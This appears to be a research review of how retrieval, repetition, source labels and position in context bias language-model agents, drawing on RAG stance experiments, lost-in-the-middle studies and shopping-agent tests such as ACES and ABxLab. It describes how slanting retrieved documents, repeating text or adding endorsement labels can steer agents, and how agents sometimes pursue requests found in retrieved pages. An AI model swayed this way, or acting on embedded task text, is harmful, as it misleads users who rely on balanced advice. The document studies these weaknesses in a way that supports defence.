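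A separate model labelled each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. Without added documents, Opus 4.8 scored +0.04. When the additions made up an average of 6.4% of the pro-and-con documents on a topic, the score was +0.12 for supportive additions and −0.13 for opposing ones. At 18.9%, the scores were +0.37 and −0.33. A score of +0.37 means supportive answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points. The other four models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also shifted toward the side the added documents took, though Google's Gemma 4-31B barely shifted in response to opposing documents.

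The search engine increased the imbalance before the model read anything. When supportive additions made up 18.9% of the pro-and-con documents, they filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in the context, or 35%. Someone who checked only the collection would have underestimated how one-sided the agent's reading was.

Yang and colleagues also tried warning the model that the material might be unbalanced and telling it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. At the highest concentration, this moved the score from +0.37 to +0.26 for supportive documents, but only from −0.33 to −0.29 for opposing ones. Changing which documents reached the model worked much better.

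The prompt told the models to answer using only the retrieved documents, and not to refuse or ask for more because the evidence was limited, so a model that leaned towards its documents was partly following instructions. This may explain why Opus 4.8's answers shifted clearly while the Codex agents' mostly didn't, although the two studies also differ in their questions, models and measures.

Extra documents supporting one answer can also lead a model to omit another correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports a test on 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One answer had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, the performance of ordinary RAG fell by up to 8%, because the models increasingly left out the correct answer that had less support.

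Changing the documents doesn't always change the outcome. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers gave Llama 3.1 slanted prompts while it gathered evidence for checking factual claims. About half of the retrieved documents differed between conditions, but the final verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%. Different documents can still support the same verdict, especially on a question of fact. Selection has more room to affect the outcome on contested policy questions, where a reasonable person could go either way.

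### Repetition and the choice of source

A ranker that scores passages one at a time can easily fill the context with near-copies. Ideally, the fifth version of an argument would add nothing to the first. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this on four models, using 1,635 yes-or-no questions with about nine web paragraphs each. Given all the paragraphs on a question, which usually included both sides, the models changed their initial answer on 10% to 22% of questions. Given only paragraphs that opposed their initial answer, they changed it on 63% to 68%.

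Paraphrases of a single opposing paragraph changed even more answers, 70% to 77%. This pattern held for all four models. For Llama 3.1-70B, distinct paragraphs were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct paragraphs came straight from the web, so clearer writing could explain part of the difference.

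Starting with one document from each side made the models harder to persuade and weakened the effect of repetition. For Llama, distinct documents then regained their advantage over paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still gave more weight to the paraphrases. Asking a model which document swayed it doesn't help much. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one with the largest effect, and Llama had correctly named it on only 26% of questions.

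In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) compared the influence of repetition with that of source authority. They gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each version to an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. It is sensible for an agent to trust a civil registry over an anonymous account on someone's date of birth.

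Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table over a social media user's. When the same user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users each had a table, the shift was 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's. Most of the effect came from repeating the text, and a second source added little. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference.

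*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports a compatible result from a simulated social platform, where agents saw a fixed number of hostile messages from either one account or many. Spreading the messages across accounts was not reliably better at changing the agents' positions, though people might reasonably find ten independent critics more convincing than one critic who posts ten times.

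Models can also favor an option because they have read more about it. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between two groups, for instance as investments, after reading more about one than the other. In seven of eight settings, models chose the less-covered group significantly less than half the time, even though a higher proportion of its record was positive. When the amount of evidence was equal, six of the eight selection rates were close to even. Of these results, this one is closest to agenda-setting, since the models seem to have treated greater coverage of a group as a reason to choose it.

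### Should an agent follow what it reads?

One objection is that an agent should change its mind when it reads relevant evidence. It would be stubborn if it gave the same advice whether it had read fifty posts for the office or fifty against it, and if it ignored its documents, it would be useless for any question its training didn't cover. If an experimenter hides half the evidence, it seems unfair to blame the agent for not knowing about it.

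What a piece of evidence shows depends on how it reached the reader. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with the two biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, and each tail halves them.

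Suppose the speaker had picked those three flips before seeing how they landed. The odds are then

$$2^3:1=8:1,$$

which is a probability of about 89% that the coin favours heads. Now suppose the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails. The other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are

$$2^3:2^7=1:16,$$

and the probability falls to about 6%. The report is true in both cases and uses the same words. A listener who knows the rule and ignores it ends up confident of the wrong thing.

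An agent rarely knows its ranker's rule that precisely, but it usually knows that there is one. In the road safety case, the five enforcement passages may be excellent evidence that cameras save lives, but they are much weaker evidence on whether cameras save more lives per euro than rebuilt junctions. The agent would be wrong to infer "the evidence supports cameras" from "everything I found supports cameras". Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. The agent has no reason to discard the enforcement studies, but it should either look for the missing evidence or say that it has compared only one kind of measure.

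People make the same mistake. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess and could leave out the others. Participants had to show they understood this rule before they began.

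Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses high, and is then shown 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 125. The two missing ones must be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is about 107. A substantial fraction of participants answered as if the visible numbers were the only ones. Enke found that a simple reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half, a far better result than Usman's warning achieved with open models. But Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer had filtered the numbers, so they could work out the correction. An agent can't do that from a general warning that a dossier may be slanted.

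Language models can account for a source's motives when the motives are easy to see. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models judge products recommended by people who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated at more than 0.78 with those of an ideal listener who considers both factors. With 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation dropped below 0.2. A ranker's influence is even harder to see than a sponsor's, because search results don't indicate what the ranker left out.

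The results on repetition stand up best to the objection, because a paraphrase or a second copy of a table contains no new evidence, so an agent that gives it extra weight can't be updating correctly. The results on questions with two correct answers are nearly as clear. Usman's main result is more ambiguous, because Llama had no indication that another fifty posts existed, and some movement towards the side it had read may have been reasonable. The models' behaviour in the test with the warning is harder to justify, because the warning gave them a reason to doubt that the dossier was representative, and most of them still followed it about as closely as before.

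## Order: how position in the context changes what a model uses

Reordering Usman's fifty posts barely changed Llama's advice. But order may matter more when a model receives twenty documents at once and has to find the one that answers a question, because of how language models combine the text in their context.

### How a model shares out its attention

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer keeps a vector for every token and updates it with information from other tokens, a step called attention. To do this, the layer computes a query vector $q_i$ for the token it is updating and a key vector $k_j$ for each token it could draw on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ as

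$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum covers every token that token $i$ may draw on. The weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some.

Suppose each of the five passages in the road safety case were a single token. The passage on junctions scores 2 against the query, and the four on cameras score 1 each. The junction passage then gets $e^2/(e^2+4e)$, or 40% of the weight, and each camera passage gets 15%. With nineteen camera passages, the junction passage's share would fall to 13%. Shuffling the passages wouldn't change these weights, because the formula doesn't refer to position.

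Position affects attention scores partly through *positional encoding*, which gives the model information about word order. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per place, counted back from the last passage, the junction passage would get 14% of the weight if it came first and 67% if it came last. The more common method, RoPE, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though much less strongly.

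The *causal mask* works in the other direction by letting each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first passage can therefore influence all the others, while the fifth can influence only itself and what follows. After several layers, the first passage influences the end of the text both directly and through every passage in between.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses a simple model of this process in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each of five one-token passages contributes, under that model, to the vector at the last position, which the language model uses to predict the next word. The final column includes *residual connections*, which add a layer's update to the old vector instead of replacing it. Here, the old vector and the update have equal weight.

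| Passage | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 46% | 21% |
| Second | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Fourth | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| Fifth | 20% | 4% | 36% |

The five passages in this example are equally relevant, but in the last column the first and fifth count for more than the middle three.

### Why the beginning and end have an advantage

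Wu and colleagues proved that in a model with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Positional encoding slows this. If the distance penalty is $m$ per token and the model has $t$ layers, the most influential token lies roughly

$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

tokens back. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is about 228 tokens, and with 48 layers it is about 456. Deeper models therefore lean further towards the start.

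In real models, the first token doesn't have all the influence, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to residual connections, which preserve recent tokens. The researchers estimated how strongly each layer of several trained models relies on these connections, then used the estimates to predict each token's influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 under the attention-only theory.

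Chowdhury found the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. Switching off RoPE, the network's position encoding, made almost no difference. After training, the broad shape remained, with sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to each token would change the output. The paper does not claim that this is the same as the ability to find a fact, or that better training couldn't overcome the bias.

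The training data also affect which positions a model neglects. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up labels in artificial sequences. Networks with positional encoding neglected the middle when the answer was always first or last, but no networks did when it was equally likely to be anywhere. Writers often put their main points in the opening and the conclusion, so ordinary text may give language models a similar bias, but these experiments didn't test that.

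Dream-7B generates text by diffusion and has no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that in short contexts, the model found facts perfectly at any position. In contexts of 8,000 tokens or more, far beyond its training length, it did better on facts near the end and showed no advantage for the beginning. The test used only 30 samples per position, but the result fits the theory that models favour early text because of the causal mask.

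The first few tokens in a context often receive a large share of a model's attention even when they mean little. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews this pattern, known as an *attention sink*, along with related findings. High attention to the start of the context is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the first document. Changing the attention weights gives better evidence. Chowdhury describes work by Hsieh and colleagues, who estimated the part of attention that depends only on position and subtracted it, after which models made better use of the middle of the context.

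### The 2023 experiment

These theories try to explain a result from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answered it. They placed that paragraph among 19 others that a retriever had picked as relevant but that did not contain the answer. Then they varied its position and measured how often each model answered correctly.

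| Place of the answer among 20 documents | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% with only the right document. With twenty documents and the answer in tenth place, it did slightly worse than with none. The effect of position depended heavily on the model. Accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and by about 4 for Claude-1.3.

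A model might favor the first search result because results are usually ranked with the best first. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the documents that didn't contain the answer and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained. The usual ranking of search results may therefore explain a little of the advantage of first place, but it can't explain the whole curve.

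### How much of it remains

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the twenty-document design with newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Differences of two or three points could partly be chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. When the researchers let DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering, the results varied even less with position.

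Li and colleagues drew the other nineteen documents at random, which makes the right document easier to spot. That probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Liu and colleagues had also tried random documents and still found that models made less use of documents in the middle.

Twenty short documents take up only a few thousand tokens, and agents often work with far more. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) planted invented facts in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and tested contexts of up to a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved the facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, especially when it had to draw an inference from a fact instead of repeating it. Its accuracy dropped to nearly 50% for facts in the middle and recovered towards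 the end. All four models are from 2025, and three are the smaller, cheaper models in their families.

The effect of position also depends on the kind of lookup. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle through 97.5% of Claude's context window when each query named a unique combination of drug, target and assay. Such a query matches only one record, whereas a question about road safety partly matches hundreds of passages. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, accuracy was highest near the edges when models had to supply a word or a paragraph, but for most models it was highest in the middle when they had to supply a sentence. *BERAG* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, still did much better when the right document was among the first four of twenty.

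Language models no longer share a single curve relating accuracy to position in the context. For plain lookup in English, position makes little difference to several strong models. But some recent models are much less accurate when the relevant information is in the middle, so an agent's developer still has to test the particular model, language and task.

### Position in real search results

In most of these tests, one document is useful and the rest are harmless. Real search results also contain passages that look relevant and lead the model to a wrong answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that a vector-based retriever put at least one strongly misleading passage in its top ten for more than 60% of queries. Better retrievers returned more of both the relevant and the misleading passages.

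Position changed the effect of both relevant and misleading passages. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen 2.5-7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%, doing best when the relevant passage came first or last. Misleading passages also did the most harm in those positions.

In a real ranking, the two effects largely cancel out. Qwen answered 68.5% of questions correctly with the top five passages in the retriever's order, 71.3% with them reversed, and 71.0% with them shuffled. Llama 3.3-70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% under all five arrangements tested, including two designed around the positions that models favour. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling.

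These averages can hide large changes in individual answers. If two orders each produce 70 correct answers out of 100, the model could still answer as many as 60 of the questions correctly under only one of them. *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that models' answers varied substantially when the researchers rearranged the top five passages, even when the passage with the answer stayed first. *Rank4Gen* (2026) also found substantial differences in performance between orderings when every passage was relevant. A developer who cares about average accuracy can mostly ignore the order of five passages, but that order may change the answer a council gets when it asks a single question.

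Order matters less when the context is short and the passages differ clearly in quality. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's answer. When the best documents came first, the first documents contributed most. Shuffling the documents evened out the contributions across positions, which suggests that the models had been responding to the documents' content.

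### Retrievers favour the opening of a passage

Order also matters inside a document, before the agent sees it, because the vector a retriever computes for a passage reflects its opening more than the rest. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites an experiment in which changes to the start of a text altered its vector more than the same changes in the middle or at the end.

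*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of two types of vector-based retriever dropped by 15.6% on average when the relevant information came late in a passage. The word-matching method BM25 was less affected, as were rerankers, which read the query and the passage together.

This means the order of information within a document affects which documents reach the agent. Suppose a report on junctions opens with three paragraphs about the history of the city's roads and gives its estimate of lives saved in the final paragraph. A vector search may rank it below a weaker report that states its conclusion first, and if it falls out of the top candidates, even a robust reranker can't recover it. Cutting documents into short passages reduces the problem, since the estimate then has a passage of its own. Still,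 an agent unaffected by the order of its context can end up reading mostly documents that put their findings first.

### Choosing between résumés and colours

Questions with one correct answer test whether a model can find it, but in many decisions an agent has read all the options and must choose the one it prefers. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, gave three small models from 2024 pairs of résumés and asked for the stronger candidate, or pairs of paint colours and asked which was better for a child's room. They showed every pair in both orders. The colours are a useful control because they don't carry the associations that names and careers do.

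The models tended to choose the first of two options when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured the first colour in the two best of four quality tiers and the second colour in the two worst. With three options, it sometimes favoured the middle one, and for one tier of colours it chose the middle every time. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard, which would make the first option more likely to be chosen if it is above the standard and less likely if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain the preference for the middle.

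Position affected GPT-4o-mini's choices much more than gender, a better-known source of bias. When the model compared a man and a woman with the same set of résumés, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time.

If a model has no preference, choosing the first option is a harmless way to break a tie. Order is a more serious problem when it makes the model choose against its preference. Yin and colleagues separated the two cases by changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 the model almost always gives its most likely answer, and at temperature 1 its choices vary from run to run.

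In their example, a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it always chooses the first option, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. Over both orders, each option wins half the time, so the model looks indifferent. If random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 is added to the first option's value, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, *b* now wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the preference for *b* that the order had hidden.

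Yin and colleagues call a preference *robust* if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0. They call it *fragile* if the choice follows position at temperature 0 but one option wins more often at temperature 1. If neither wins more often, the model may be indifferent. For colours, the models' choices followed position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0 in all twelve combinations of model and quality tier. Eight of the twelve showed a significant preference at temperature 1, so in those cases the order had been overriding a real, if slight, preference.

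The test relies on first place helping both options about equally. If it helped *b* more than *a*, *b* could win more often overall even if the model didn't prefer it. The researchers also chose pairs of colours in which neither colour won consistently, so the results apply to close decisions, where picking the wrong option usually matters little. Shopping agents face similar choices, but prices and ratings can make the better option much clearer.

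Newer models still show some bias of this kind. Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among the four options in multiple-choice exam questions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to think step by step, its accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 1.5 points in English and 2.2 points in Chinese.

### When a model answers the wrong question

Most experiments on order measure whether a model uses an item or prefers it, not whether the model's goal has changed. Suppose the council's agent has five passages, and the third is a strong study of junctions. If the agent writes its recommendation as though the study weren't there, it has failed to use it, and asking it to reread the passages may fix this. If it discusses the study fairly but picks cameras because they came first, the order has changed which of two life-saving measures it prefers,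 though in both cases its goal is still to save lives.

The closest experiment to a change of goal varied where the task appeared in the context. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long context. When the surrounding text was encyclopedia articles and news, most of the five models in the first round did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens.

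They then surrounded the target problem with similar problems and their solutions. At 64,000 tokens, the older MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% correct with the target at the end to 8% with it in the middle. Four newer models did better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their end-position scores, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the context. Three of the four reasoned at length before answering, so the remedy that worked for Li and colleagues was not enough here.

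Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different problem. Among the first five models, 76% of errors with the target in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. Some matches are coincidence, since the answers are often small whole numbers, but the difference is too large for coincidence to be the main explanation. The models could solve the target problem when it was clear which problem to solve. In contexts of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy.

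An agent that reads a forum thread or a list of open tickets is in a similar position, because the pages it retrieves contain other people's questions and requests. It might start working on one of those instead of its original task. That would change its working priority, and if it never returned to the original task, the effect on the user would be much the same as a change of goal. Zhang and colleagues note that their result could reflect interference from similar questions more than an effect of position, and they tested only 50 problems per condition. They also didn't put the target at the beginning, where an agent's standing instructions usually are and where the theories predict an advantage.

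A direct test would put an option that clearly serves the agent's instruction less well in the favoured position. Multiple-choice exams come close, since the instruction is to pick the correct answer. But a model that picks a wrong answer in the favoured position may not know the right one, so the test would need options whose merits the model can identify in any other order.

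## Ranked lists: how position and labels affect shopping agents

Online shopping allows something close to this test. A product's price and rating are the same anywhere on the page, so an agent can recognise the better offer in any order. Researchers who control the shop can shuffle the products and attach labels at random. The largest randomised experiments on agents that choose from ranked lists have also been in shopping.

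### Eight products in random places

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The agent searches for a product such as toothpaste or a washing machine and gets a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. In the prompt, the researchers tell the agent that the buyer has no particular requirements and ask for a product that would suit a typical person. The agent explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. It chooses from the screenshot alone, since there are no other pages to open.

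For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the listings and varied the prices, ratings and review counts around real values from Amazon. They also assigned three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few items remained. Because positions were random, a product's quality can't explain why it sold better in one position than in another.

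To separate these influences, they fitted a conditional logit model, which economists use to explain choices among several options. The model gives each product a score, called its utility, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_j=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

The utility $U_j$ is a sum of points for the product's row, column, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. Fitting the model finds the points that best predict the agent's choices.

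For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 points to a product's score compared with the bottom row, and being in the first column added 1.122 compared with the fourth. The second and third columns scored about the same as the fourth (differences of 0.019 and −0.013). A product's chance of being chosen is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If all eight products were identical except for position, the top-left product would have a weight of $e^{1.045+1.122}=8.73$, the bottom-right product would have a weight of $e^0=1$, and the eight weights would add up to 23.36. GPT-4.1 would therefore choose the top-left product 37% of the time (8.73/23.36) and the bottom-right product 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% each if position made no difference.

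The same calculation for the other two models gives quite different patterns.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

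All three models favour the top row, but they favour different positions within it. GPT-4.1's preference for the top left might come from treating a high rank as a sign of quality, but that doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 chooses the top-left product less often than chance and favours the two beside it.

These percentages apply to identical products, and a good position doesn't get every product chosen. When the researchers kept the original prices and ratings and shuffled only the order of the listings, 1,000 times per category, the agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

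Position can still cost the buyer a lot. The model uses the logarithm of price, so a seller who gains $\beta$ points can multiply the price by $e^{\beta/|\beta_{\text{price}}|}$ and sell as much as before. GPT-4.1's price coefficient was −1.612, so moving up one row, from the bottom to the top, was worth a 91% higher price ($e^{1.045/1.612}=1.91$). The figure was 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, position therefore did more than break ties. Their figures are rough, because the researchers mostly varied each price by much less than a factor of two.

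### Model updates and lists without pictures

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preview version had a tiny preference for the bottom row, but the new version preferred the top row, with the top-row coefficient rising from −0.071 to +0.586. One Fitbit watch's share of sales in its category also fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing about the watches had changed.

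A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Between early August and late September 2025, the top-row coefficient of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. A developer who measures an agent's position bias once can't assume the result will still hold two months later.

Position also affected agents' choices when Allouah and colleagues gave them the same kind of product data as a ranked, text-only list instead of screenshots. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the first product 30% of the time and the last 4%, with the share falling at every step down the list. GPT-4.1 chose the first product 27% of the time and the last 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the third product most often, at 22%, though that estimate comes from a fifth as many trials.

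Position therefore affects agents' choices even without pictures, but the effect depends on the layout. Claude Sonnet 4 undervalued items in the first column of the grid but strongly preferred the first item in the list.

The researchers left out extended reasoning for all three agents because it makes shopping agents slow. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They again report that position effects differ between models, that a sponsored label lowers a product's chances of being chosen, and that a platform's endorsement raises them.

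### What a label adds

Labels are a clean test of agenda cueing because they signal importance without adding information about the product. The table shows how labels change an agent's chance of choosing a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label and format | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored, screenshot | 8.0% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored, text list | 1.8% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
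| Overall Pick, screenshot | 19.9% | 24.3% | 42.6% |
| Overall Pick, text list | 55.6% | 58.4% | 72.7% |

The shop's endorsement had a large effect in every case. In the screenshots, it at least doubled the product's chances of being chosen, or came very close. The low-stock label had little effect, and where its effect was clear, it made the agents less likely to choose the product.

Endorsements had even more influence in the text list. This may be because each item in the list has a separate field for whether the product is an Overall Pick, which is harder to miss than a badge in a picture. These results suggest that plain data is less neutral than a web page, contrary to what designers of shopping interfaces for agents may expect.

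An agent has some reason to trust such a label, because a shop knows about sales and returns that the agent can't see, though the shop also has its own profits to consider. In the experiment the label was random and uninformative, but the agent couldn't tell that from a single page.

All three agents marked products down for a sponsored label, but the label is less of a protection than it seems, because in a real shop an advertiser also pays for a better position. For GPT-4.1, moving up a row adds 1.045 points and the label subtracts 0.248. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would rise to about 20% as a sponsored product in the top row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel, and the chance rises to only 11%. An agent can therefore discount advertising in its stated reasoning and still buy the advertised product more often because of its position.

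### Two products in two tabs

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead used their software ABxLab, which intercepts web pages and edits them before the agent reads them. The agent has two product pages open in separate browser tabs. It reads them as text, writes down its thoughts and a short memory before each action, and puts one product in the cart.

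The main experiment used 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each message appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither. The researchers chose pairs with equal ratings and edited the pages to make the prices equal too. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models.

The order effect is the change in a product's chance of being chosen when the agent views it first instead of second. The agent has to pick one of the two products, so an effect of −50 points means that it picks the first 25% of the time and the second 75%. The table gives the order effect, in percentage points, for a selection of models.

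| Chooser | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −22.1 | −50.5 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

With the original pairs, 4 of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect. The number rose to 13 when the two products had equal ratings, and stayed there when their prices were equal too. Twelve of those 13 preferred the second product. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model that chose the first product at least 94% of the time in all three conditions.

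Cherep and colleagues infer that agents apply rules in sequence, looking first at the rating, then at the price if the ratings are equal, and only then at weaker cues. GPT-5 fits this description well. In the original pairs, a higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 61.8 points, and a lower price raised them by 24.5. When the ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose to 75.5 points.

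A simpler account would also explain why matching the products makes order effects larger. A bias of the same size changes more decisions when neither product is clearly better. Suppose an agent adds half a point to the utility of whichever product it views second. If the two products are otherwise equal, the logit formula gives the second a 62% chance of being chosen and the first a 38% chance, a gap of about 24 points. If one product is better by 3 points, it is chosen 97% of the time when viewed second and 92% when viewed first, a gap of about 5 points.

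Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Their human baseline comes from 30 participants who each made 50 choices between the same original pairs. The order effect among these participants was 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

Ratings affected most models far more than people, by over 30 points compared with 5. The difference is much less clear for order. People never saw the matched pairs, so their 4-point order effect shouldn't be compared with Gemini's −50.5. In the original pairs, four models had smaller order effects than people did. People also barely responded to price or ratings, which suggests they chose by features the experiment didn't vary, such as the product's appearance.

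When ratings and prices were equal, the nudges moved choices by roughly 10 to 60 points in 14 of the 17 models. The strongest was the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", were real reasons to buy, so part of the effect is what a sensible shopper would do. The Wirecutter claim is more like the Overall Pick label in ACES, and agents gave a lot of weight to both.

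### Opening a listing and choosing it

In ACES the agent sees everything at once, and in ABxLab both pages are already open. Real shops have long lists, and an agent has to decide which listings to open before it can compare them. Position can therefore affect a purchase at two points:

$$P(\text{buy } j)=P(\text{inspect } j)\times P(\text{buy } j\mid \text{inspect } j)$$

Suppose an agent opens the first listing 90% of the time and the sixth 45% of the time, and buys either product 20% of the time after opening its listing. It then buys the first product 18% of the time and the sixth 9%. Someone who saw only the sales would conclude that the agent prefers products at the top, although it judged every product it opened in the same way. The fix here is to make the agent open more listings, because improving how it compares the ones it has opened would not change the result.

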